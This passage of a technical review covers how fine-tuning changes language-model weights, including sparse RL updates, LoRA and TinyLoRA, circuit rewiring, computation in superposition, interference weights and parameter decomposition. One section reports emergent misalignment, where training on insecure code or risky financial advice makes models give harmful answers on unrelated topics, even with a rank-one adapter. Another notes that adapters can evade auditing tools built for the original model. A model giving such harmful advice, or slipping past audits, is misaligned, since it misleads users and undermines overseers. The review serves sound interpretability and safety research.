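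In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that rounding makes updates look sparse, but argue that it doesn't fully explain the sparsity. They recounted the changed weights in published models, using a test equivalent to exact equality in bf16, and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The higher-precision copy of the weights accumulates small updates, so steady updates in one direction would eventually change the rounded copy too. Weights that stay the same for thousands of steps must therefore have received very small updates, or updates that cancelled out.

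They also found that the visible changes fall in similar places across training runs. In five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, the changed weights of one set of query matrices had an average overlap of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match and chance would give 0.43. The overlap disappeared when they rotated the model's axes without changing its function, so the pattern depends on the basis in which the model stores its weights. Some of the overlap may come from rounding, because a small weight needs a smaller update to change visibly, and the same weights were small at the start of all five runs.

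The number of weights that change also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The usual one, AdamW, rescales each weight's gradient, so that weights with small gradients move about as far as the others. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. The models did about as well on mathematics problems and somewhat better on programming ones, even though only 0.02 to 0.46% of their weights changed, compared with roughly 8 to 13% under AdamW.

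Reinforcement learning changes almost every weight in the precise copy of a model, but most of the stored weights in the version people download stay the same. The weights that do change in the downloaded version are enough to produce the new behaviour. The small subnetwork is real in that sense, but training did not act only on it.

### From full-rank updates to LoRA

The singular value decomposition expresses any change to a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. Their input directions are orthogonal to each other, and so are their output directions. Each rank-one matrix has a strength, called its singular value, and the rank of the change is the number of nonzero singular values.

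The sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured had, on average, between 99.2% and 99.8% of the highest possible rank. A sparse change can have full rank, like the change to a matrix's diagonal in the first section. In the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, every training method produced full-rank updates. A full-rank update can have thousands of directions per matrix, but rank includes directions that have almost no effect, so it is a poor measure of how many directions the new behaviour needs.

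To learn that, one can restrict the update and see whether training still works. Chunyuan Li and colleagues did this in 2018 with a measure called intrinsic dimension. Instead of training all n weights θ, they trained a short list v of d numbers and set

θ = θ₀ + Pv

where θ₀ is the starting point and P is a fixed random matrix with n rows and d columns. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that achieves a chosen share of normal performance, usually 90%. Since P is dense, changing even one entry of v changes nearly every weight. Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2020, and argued that fine-tuning works so well because it has a low intrinsic dimension.

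Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, restricts each matrix separately. It freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the model uses

W′ = W + AB

W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, so the change AB has rank at most r. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. Adding AB to W still changes almost every entry, for the reason given in the previous section. LoRA became popular because it saves memory, but researchers can also use it to test how few trainable numbers fine-tuning needs.

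### How small can the update be?

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) combined the two ideas in a method called TinyLoRA. For each matrix, the method takes the two strongest directions in its singular value decomposition and trains only how to recombine them. A few trainable numbers, multiplied by fixed random matrices, determine the recombination, and many matrices can share the same numbers. Training just 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

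The 76% may overstate the gain. In a second set of results, from a different training setup, the model already scored 88.2% before fine-tuning, and training 13 numbers raised this only to 91.8%. Harder tests give better evidence. Across six benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. The 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 numbers produced 87% of it.

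This is the clearest support for the idea that a few changes in function can require changes to many weights. Each of the 13 numbers alters almost every entry of the matrices it controls, at least before rounding, yet given the original model and the random matrices, those 13 numbers specify the entire update. They may not correspond to 13 changes in behaviour, however, because each affects the model's output on nearly every input.

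Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Two of their other findings would fit this explanation. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems before. Supervised fine-tuning also did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few trainable numbers. With 120, it scored 84% on GSM8K, barely above its 83% with 13, while reinforcement learning reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning requires a model to learn the wording of example answers as well as what makes them right. All the tests were in mathematics, so it isn't clear how far the result extends.

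Supervised fine-tuning also works well when it trains millions of numbers instead of a few dozen, even at rank one. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one change to each of the seven matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. These changes achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, they raised the score from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% for full fine-tuning.

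A rank-one change computes a single number from its input, so the whole adapter computes only 448 numbers at each token, and one can check what text makes each number large. A language model rated 22% of them as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons. One, for example, responded to the word "Wait". Ward and colleagues could not show that the corresponding directions cause the behaviour they seem to represent. Pushing the activations along them had no noticeable effect until the push was more than 50 times the normal size, and then the model tended to backtrack whichever direction was used. The meanings therefore describe when a direction is active, which is weaker evidence than identifying a circuit would require.

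These experiments all restrict the update before training, but other researchers train normally and decompose the update afterwards. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* reports that the strongest rank-one part of a reinforcement-learning update accounts for most of the gain in reasoning, despite being less than half of the update by size. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds such updates to models that answer questions about images. The full update gave 76.7% on the MathVista benchmark. Keeping only the strongest rank-one part of each matrix's update, and scaling it up to the size of the original, gave 81.0%. Using the best overall strength instead of matrix-by-matrix scaling, the rank-one parts gave 78.5%. The weaker parts apparently helped little on these tests, though they may matter for behaviour the tests don't cover.

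### One direction, many behaviours

A low-rank weight change can have broad effects, so limiting an adapter to rank one does not make it a safe way to change a single behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then produced the same kind of effect with a rank-one adapter, which for any input can only add some multiple of the same fixed vector to the output of the matrix it modifies.

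In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model rate the answers. The rate of coherent but harmful answers rose sharply soon after training began, both with a single rank-one adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. But the model's compliance with harmful requests, measured with a standard test, did not change strongly.

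Their other results show why the adapter should be interpreted cautiously. Training on safe advice seemed to undo the misalignment within 40 examples and protect the model from further bad data, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's direction. They saw such a turn in the first phase of training but not in the later phases, although the model's behaviour changed in those phases too.

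One could count the result as a single functional change, since "gives harmful advice" is one description, or as a separate change for each subject on which the answers got worse. The adapter's rank doesn't determine which count is right. It limits how the adapter can change one matrix, but the effect on the output depends on later layers, which can respond to the same vector differently in different contexts. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a similar combination in Qwen2.5-32B, where misaligned answers were rare but covered many subjects.

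### How LoRA and full fine-tuning differ

A model trained with LoRA can match a fully fine-tuned one on the task but differ from it internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares the singular value decompositions of the weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning leaves the strongest directions of each matrix mostly unchanged. LoRA adds "intruder dimensions", which are strong new directions unlike those in the original matrix. These make the model forget some of what it learned in its original training. Two models with the same score on a new task can therefore compute different functions on older tasks.

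New directions in the weights can also produce new directions in the activations. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, tools that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. Autoencoders trained on the original model failed to reconstruct what the adapters contributed. Adapters of higher rank activated more features, but at every rank the adapters' directions lay at about 74 degrees to the original ones, where 90 would be completely unrelated. An auditor who uses only tools made for the original model could miss much of what an adapter does.

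*Structure Over Scale* (2026) shows that raising LoRA's rank limit may not bring it closer to full fine-tuning, because training may not use the extra freedom. The paper measures effective rank, which gives less weight to weak directions than ordinary rank does. In reinforcement learning with a model of about 8 billion weights, adapters of rank 1 and 4 performed well. Raising the limit from 8 to 256 increased the effective rank only modestly, and performance collapsed at 256. Two other kinds of adapter, DoRA and QuanTA, produced updates of higher effective rank than full fine-tuning did, while training less than 0.6% of the weights. The number of trainable weights and the rank limit are therefore poor guides to the effective rank of an update.

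### Do the circuits change?

Although fine-tuning changes many weights, early comparisons of circuits suggested that it mostly builds on the model's existing mechanisms and adds or removes few. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of which object is where in a passage, and found that fine-tuning strengthened the mechanism the original model already used. Jain and colleagues (2023) trained small models on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning often added a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities. An ability that seemed lost could return after a little more training.

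Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies often chose tasks the original model could already do, which left little to learn. They designed five kinds of mathematical task that models do poorly before fine-tuning: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. Full fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B from 15.7% to 91.5% on sequences, for example, and from 18.3% to 79.2% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300. They also trained GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on addition and subtraction.

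Wang and colleagues searched for the circuit again at ten points during training. They ran the model on a problem and on a corrupted version, such as one with a different operator, and used gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one edge carried the corrupted value. They kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores. In Pythia, these circuits had a faithfulness above 70% on every task, both before and after training. In the three tasks they highlight, the rate of change was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes, and edges also changed more than nodes in the other tasks and models. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little. They conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits by rewiring existing components.

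The evidence for rewiring is weaker than it looks because a count of changed edges can overstate the number of functional changes, just as a count of changed weights can. Edges are bound to change more than nodes. If a node in the circuit has ten edges and training replaces three of them, 30% of its edges have changed but the node is still there. The edge change rate also adds up changes between successive checkpoints, so an edge that drops just below the 5% cut-off and later returns counts twice. And because every later component reads from the residual stream, one change in what a head writes can alter the scores of many edges.

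A faithful circuit reproduces a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Before fine-tuning, the model got only 18% of its sums right, so its circuit was largely a circuit for getting sums wrong. Finding a different circuit after fine-tuning is therefore less surprising than it would be if the model could already do the task. Wang and colleagues may well be right that learning a new skill changes circuits more than improving an old one does, but the two studies used different tasks, models and methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

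The paper's best evidence that the changed edges matter comes from an experiment with LoRA's rank. It raised the rank in the five layers where the most edges had changed, then compared this with the same increase in five random layers. Accuracy on sequences was 92.2% with the chosen layers and 81.7% with the random ones. On sums up to 300, it was 82.7% and 77.5%. The edge changes therefore show where extra rank helps, but not how many mechanisms are new.

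Choosing those layers requires fine-tuning the model once first. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) chooses layers before any fine-tuning, using 30 examples and path patching, which swaps activations along particular routes through the network. Adapting only 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 layers gave an average score of 47.8% on mathematics problems, compared with 45.5% when LoRA adapted all 28. If the best layers to adapt can be identified before fine-tuning, then fine-tuning presumably relies a good deal on existing structure, as Prakash and colleagues found.

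Comparing circuits at the level of heads and MLP layers can also miss real differences. Wang and colleagues found very similar patterns of node and edge changes with LoRA and full fine-tuning, although the two methods can leave quite different directions in the weights. A circuit graph at this level shows that one component affects another, but not which direction carries the effect.

### Measuring the change in function

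Measuring directly how much the model's function changed requires comparing outputs, which none of these measurements do. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions mainly at a small number of tokens where several continuations were already plausible. At these tokens, training makes a better one of those continuations more likely. Rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices, with less than 0.5% as many weights as the model, were enough to match the accuracy of the fully trained models on two mathematics benchmarks. "Few functional changes, many weights" is a fair description of this kind of training if it refers to the weights before rounding.

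This description fits less well when training teaches a model something new. Supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar text changes nearly all the weights, even after rounding, and according to Morris and colleagues it needs 100 to 1,000 times as many trainable parameters as reinforcement learning to reach the same performance. The arithmetic tasks of Wang and colleagues may be another exception, although we can't tell from their edge counts how large it is.

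Shenfeld and colleagues tested which measurements best predict how much a model forgets when it is fine-tuned. They fine-tuned a small image classifier in many ways and measured the KL divergence between its outputs on the new task before and after training. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for between 34% and 58%. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones did. In language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

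In these experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning because their outputs stayed closer to the original model's. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the classifier on the correct labels that required the smallest change in its outputs, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

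## How can one dense weight matrix hold many circuits?

A simple change in behaviour can alter nearly every weight in a matrix. A matrix full of nonzero weights can also be the sum of many simple circuits, each of which would be easy to read on its own. Circuits can share neurons if only a few circuits are in use on any one input. Researchers call this computation in superposition. It is harder than storing more features than there are neurons, because the network must also compute something with each feature, using only one nonlinear step per neuron.

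### Twelve circuits in nine neurons

We can arrange the nine neurons of a layer in a grid with rows 1-2-3, 4-5-6 and 7-8-9. The three rows, three columns and six diagonals (counting those that wrap round the edge, such as 2-6-7) make twelve groups of three neurons, and no two groups share more than one neuron. We assign each group to one circuit. A circuit is on when its three neurons are all at 1, and it should then switch on a group in the next layer, which has the same grid. Each row circuit switches on the next row down (the bottom row switches on the top one), and every other circuit switches on the same group in the next layer.

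Each circuit is a rank-one matrix with nine nonzero weights of 1/3, one from each neuron it reads to each neuron it writes to. The twelve circuits add up to a 9-by-9 matrix with 63 nonzero weights out of 81, and 36 of those are sums over two or three circuits. Neuron 1, for example, has a weight of 1 to neuron 1 of the next layer, 2/3 to neurons 4, 5 and 6, and 1/3 to neurons 7, 8 and 9. A singular value decomposition could not recover the twelve circuits, because it splits a 9-by-9 matrix into at most nine parts.

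When the middle row is on, with neurons 4, 5 and 6 at 1, its circuit adds 1 to neurons 7, 8 and 9, as it should. But each of the nine column and diagonal circuits shares one neuron with the middle row, so it also responds, at a third of full strength. Together these nine circuits add 1 to every neuron in the next layer. This unwanted contribution is called interference. The bottom row is then at 2 and every other neuron is at 1, so a bias of −1 on each neuron removes the interference before the ReLU is applied.

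The method fails if two circuits are on at once. The interference then adds 2 to every neuron, and after the bias of −1 all twelve groups appear to be on. A bias of −2 would fix this, but it would also turn off a circuit that was on by itself.

Interference also complicates ablation. If we delete the other eleven circuits while the middle row is on, the bottom row receives only 1, the bias cancels it, and the output disappears. The circuit would fail a standard sufficiency test, even though we built it into the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a related problem with random interference. The contributions of the inactive circuits normally almost cancel out, but deleting only those that lower the output can change it a lot. The paper concludes that these circuits are slightly involved in the computation, but that a description without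 them is usually more useful.

Two overlapping groups in the grid are about 70 degrees apart. Wider layers have room for directions that are much closer to perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 3%, so each circuit disturbs the others far less, although there can be many more circuits.

### How many circuits fit?

A small circuit with d neurons per layer has d² weights between one layer and the next, so T such circuits have Td². A layer of a large network with D neurons has D² weights. Unless the circuits' weights follow a pattern that makes them compressible, the network needs about as many weights as the circuits have in total, so T can be at most about D²/d². In a network 4,096 neurons wide, the limit is about 262,000 circuits of width 8, compared with 512 if every circuit had its own neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) emphasised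 in *Circuits in Superposition* that the limit depends on the circuits' total number of weights, not their number of neurons.

Adler and Shavit (2024) made the counting argument rigorous in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose a network must be able to output 1,000 on/off features in any order. There are 1,000! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that takes a 33-by-33 matrix. The same argument applies to computing a chosen list of ANDs, where each output is on only if two particular features are both on. For these tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whatever the architecture, even if no more than two features are ever on and the network may make some errors. That is far fewer than the exponential number of features they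 can represent without computing anything.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit, computing m′ chosen ANDs without error with on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers. Their basic version assumes that the number of features active at once stays below a constant. Allowing v active features multiplies the required network size by a factor of order v·2ᵛ·log m, where m is the number of input features. With ten active features, v·2ᵛ alone is over 10,000.

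Circuits that handle continuous values are harder to combine because their errors build up. Bushnaq and Mendel's original calculation of these errors was wrong for networks with several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected it with a new design, in which the weight matrix of layer l is

W_l = Σ_t E_t w_t U_t

where w_t is the small weight matrix of circuit t. U_t reads the circuit's values from the large network, and E_t writes the results back. As in the grid, each circuit neuron has copies in several network neurons, and two circuits overlap in at most one of the copies. The design assumes that

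- only z circuits are active at once, far fewer than D/d
- inactive circuits have all their neurons at zero
- inactive circuits ignore small amounts of noise
- the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated.

In the first layer, the error in an active circuit is about √((z−1)d/D), relative to a signal of about 1. From the second layer on, it is about √((l−1)zTd²/D²), which depends on the total number of circuits, T, because the matrix still contains the weights of inactive circuits. Active circuits leak into inactive ones, and some of this leaks back in the next layer. With D = 4,096, d = 8, z = 3 and 2,000 circuits, the formulas give an error of about 6% in layer 1, 15% in layer 2 and 45% in layer 10, ignoring constant factors. To keep even the worst errors small, T must stay below about D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors.

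These constants matter in practice. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the framework by setting a network's weights by hand to perform many two-dimensional rotations. The network worked when T(d/D)² was below about 0.004. If the same threshold held in the example above, about 1,050 circuits would fit, only twice as many as without sharing. Sharing would help only if the network were more than 250 times as wide as each circuit.

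*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which the network must compute the AND of every pair of m on/off features. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. In the paper's solution, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two features in its subset are on. To check whether two particular features are both on, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both. Other features activate a few of these neurons, but averaging reduces the resulting error.

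If at most a fixed number s of features are on at once, the number of neurons needed for an error below ε grows only as a power of log m. This doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's limit, because each input feature has its own input coordinate and the weights that read off the answers don't count as part of the network. But the proof uses a width proportional to log⁸m/ε². With natural logarithms, a constant of 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, this takes fewer neurons than using one per pair of features only above roughly 400,000 features. For deep networks that keep their features in superposition throughout, Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with layers that reduce errors. Such a network, with a width of about m^(2/3), can reproduce a logical circuit of width m on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

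They also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents the AND of every pair, meaning that one can read off each answer with a small error. So being able to read a result off a layer is weak evidence that the network uses it.

The designs prove that a dense matrix can hold many circuits, and the lower bounds limit how many. Neither shows how a given language model works. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and some researchers think the field has overstated superposition.

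### Sixty-four circuits or eight?

Even when we know exactly how someone built a network, the number of circuits can depend on how we count. Gibson (2025), in *Block structured computation in superposition*, designed a network that makes no errors as long as exactly one circuit is active. In a small version, eight neurons in each layer can hold the signal, and the input includes a label (i, j) that selects a circuit. The signal starts in neuron i. A large negative bias silences every neuron in the next layer except neuron j, so the signal moves there. In the layer after that, it returns to neuron i. The weight from i to j in a given layer therefore belongs to only one circuit. With eight choices each for i and j, there are 64 circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a version of this network with layers of width 21, which is much less than 64.

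If we ignore the weights that handle the labels, each circuit's part of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix with a single nonzero entry. The eight circuits that start from neuron 3 all have their entries in the same column, so their sum also has rank one, and we can treat it as one component. Doing the same for every starting neuron leaves eight rank-one components in place of 64. We could also group the circuits by the neuron they end at, which gives a different set of eight. The 64 circuits and both sets of eight components add up to the same weights.

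Whichever way we count, every component has rank one and each input needs only one component, so neither rank nor the number of components needed per input tells us which count to choose. Preferring the fewest components in total would favour eight.

Bushnaq and colleagues prefer 64 circuits to eight merged components because each merged component does several unrelated jobs. Their method for splitting up a model's weights therefore penalises components that are needed often. For an input that needs one component, the penalty is log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of inputs that need that component. If 6,400 inputs use the 64 circuits equally often, each circuit is needed 100 times and the penalty per input is about 6.7. Each merged component is needed 800 times, so the penalty per input is about 9.6. They say they are not confident that this penalty is the best choice. It suits someone who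 wants to remove one behaviour, because deleting a merged component would remove eight. But the weights don't require this preference for 64, which comes from the purpose of the description.

### What does training find?

Researchers have also studied compressed computation, in which a small network is trained to compute more functions than it has neurons. In a toy model from *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 50 neurons seemed to compute 100 separate ReLU functions, with less error than a network that computed only 50 of them. But Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the model was mixing its inputs through a noisy residual stream. So even if a network has less error than it could get by using one neuron per function, its circuits may not share neurons.

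Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The main network had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs formed by 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time. It learned a solution unlike the theoretical designs. Each neuron had a substantial weight from every input, and each weight took one of two values, typically about 0.1 (for roughly three quarters of the inputs) or −0.25. Which inputs got which value seemed random.

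To see how this computes an AND, take any two inputs and sort the neurons by the weights they have for those two. Group A has the positive weight for both, group C has the negative weight for both, and groups B1 and B2 have one of each. With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, the groups give these outputs:

| Group (its two weights) | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
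|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1 and 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 (0.1 and −0.25) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (−0.25 and 0.1) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C (−0.25 and −0.25) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four times (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. The third active input adds noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces it. Every neuron belongs to one of the four groups for every pair, so it contributes to all 4,950 answers. The network did not separate the circuits even with 4,950 neurons, enough to have one for each pair.

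Newgas calculates that the dense solution makes smaller errors than the sparse design of Hänni and colleagues when few inputs are on. This is partly because the network is small. In the sparse design, each neuron reads a share of the inputs equal to log²m/√d, where m is the number of inputs and d is the number of neurons. With 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and natural logarithms, that share is about 67%, so the design only becomes sparse in much wider layers. However, once about ten inputs were on at a time, training began to produce cruder dense solutions, some of which roughly added the two inputs together.

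The network in this task also doesn't face the main difficulty Linsefors and Bushnaq identified, which is stopping noise from passing between circuits, because it has only one layer of ReLU neurons and its inputs arrive without interference. They expect each circuit in a deeper network to use only a small share of the neurons, because any neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. In Linsefors' preliminary experiments, one-layer networks learned sparse connections when trained on noisy inputs but not on clean ones. If this holds up, we can infer little from Newgas's result about how circuits share neurons in the later layers of a language model.

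### Interference in a trained transformer

The clearest evidence of interference in a trained language model comes from a one-layer transformer with only 2.9 million weights, which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 learned features that are easier to interpret, then calculated the direct effects, which they call virtual weights, of each token, position and feature on the others and on the output. A virtual weight depends on how closely the direction one part writes to the residual stream aligns with the direction another part reads.

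The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million virtual weights directly connecting a current token to a possible next token. All of them come from two matrices with about 2.1 million weights in total, and they pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. Training therefore can't set each one independently. A change that improves one prediction also changes others, and some of the resulting connections are useless or harmful. Turner and colleagues call these interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) had already studied them in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

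In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" straight to the output instead favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection does little harm because other paths through the model far outweigh it. But someone who read the circuit from the largest weights would start with a useless connection.

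Turner and colleagues therefore measured two other properties of virtual weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimate it as

½ × average of Var_p(a)

where a lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance uses the model's own probabilities p for the next token. This approximates the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the weight. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when they ablate it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

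The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its helpfulness. Some large weights were useful, such as those for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but others were not. For a feature that responds to line breaks, the largest positive weights came from the token's position in the text, but a second path through the attention heads cancelled nearly all of their effect. Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

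Many of the virtual weights hardly matter. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million, far more than the original model's 2.9 million weights. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the original number, performance fell sharply. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Some of these were too close to zero to be sure of, but tens of percent of the sample were clearly helpful.

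An estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the summed helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. These estimates treat each weight separately, so removing many at once could have a different effect.

The experiment shows interference in a model trained on real text, but not how many circuits the model contains. Larger models may have interference weights too. Anthropic's interpretability team had earlier found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens, but had not tested whether these weights were interference.

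Removing interference did not make the tiny model sparse. Turner and colleagues suspect the remaining density comes from describing the model in terms of individual tokens and these particular features. They think a different basis, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or part of speech, might describe the same computation with far fewer weights.

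## How can a network's weights be split into separate mechanisms?

We knew which twelve circuits the nine-neuron grid contained because we had put them there. Nobody has such a list for a trained network, and we can't work one out from the weights alone, because there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of other matrices. For example, the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, equals e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ for any two perpendicular vectors e₁ and e₂ of length 1. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), each term copies one coordinate. With (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the first term has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), the second has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and they also add up to the identity.

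We can use the inputs to choose between the splits. If every input is a multiple of either (0.6, 0.8) or (−0.8, 0.6), the second split needs only one part for each input, while the first needs both. But if the inputs point in all directions, any such split needs both parts for nearly every input, so it makes more sense to treat the identity as one mechanism of rank two.

Parameter decomposition applies this idea to whole networks. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and searches for a split in which the network needs only a few components for any one input.

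### Four requirements

*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which introduced the approach in January 2025, gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may belong to neurons in several layers, but they still form a single vector in parameter space. When the network uses the fact, changing the weights along that vector changes the output. On all other inputs, deleting the vector would have no effect.

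Bushnaq and colleagues, whose 2026 version of the method is the most developed, list four requirements for a set of components:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- On each input, one can remove the components that the network doesn't need, in any combination and wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

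The first requirement is stricter than the usual test of faithfulness, which compares outputs, because very different weights can produce the same outputs. Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could count as one component. The list is based on the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best explanation of some data is the shortest. Here the aim is a short description of the parts that the network uses on each input.

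Since the requirements can conflict, the methods turn them into penalties and use gradient descent on the components to minimize a weighted sum of the penalties. The network's own weights stay fixed. The resulting components depend partly on how heavily the researchers weight each penalty. The researchers also assume that the network is modular, meaning that it doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise the methods would have nothing to separate.

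### From attributions to random removal

In the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), each component has as many parameters as the whole network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It adds up the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network with only those weights, and adjusts the components so that the output matches the original network's. Another penalty, on the singular values of the components' matrices, favours low-rank components. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including one component for each feature that a small network held in superposition.

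The method was impractical for larger models. Splitting a model with a billion weights into a thousand components would take a trillion numbers. The method also worked only for a narrow range of settings, and researchers had to choose k in advance, although they would rarely know how many mechanisms a real model uses at once. Gradients can also be misleading. If a ReLU neuron's total input is −1 and one component contributes −3, the gradient is zero, but removing that component would raise the input to 2 and switch the neuron on.

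Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. Their method splits each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads the input along v_c and writes to the output along u_c. For a 768-by-768 matrix, each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers, compared with about 590,000 for the full matrix. The number of subcomponents can exceed the matrix's rank, so each of the grid's twelve circuits could have its own. A mechanism that has higher rank or spans several matrices appears as several subcomponents that are necessary at the same times, and researchers have to group them afterwards. In a toy model that contains a 2-by-2 identity matrix, the method finds two subcomponents that are both in use on every input, and it doesn't matter which two it finds because only their sum is meaningful.

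The method replaces k with a causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. If g is 1, removing any of the subcomponent should change the output. If g is 0, one should be able to remove all or part of it without changing the output. Measuring this directly would mean testing every combination of removals, so a small neural network learns to predict g. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

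m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, one with g = 0.4 gets a random strength between 0.4 and 1, and one with g = 0 can get any strength at all. One penalty requires the output to match the original model's, which pushes g up. Another penalises every g above 0. As a result, g should stay high only where removing the subcomponent does damage.

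The stochastic method recovered the mechanisms of all the toy models used to test APD, and of two harder ones on which APD struggled.

### Why one must be able to remove the rest in any combination

Bushnaq and colleagues use an obviously worthless decomposition to explain why it isn't enough to delete the subcomponents a network doesn't need, rather than give them random strengths. For each training input x, the decomposition includes a made-up set of weights θ_x that gives the right output on x and is labeled as needed only on x. One last component equals the original weights minus all the others and is labeled as never needed.

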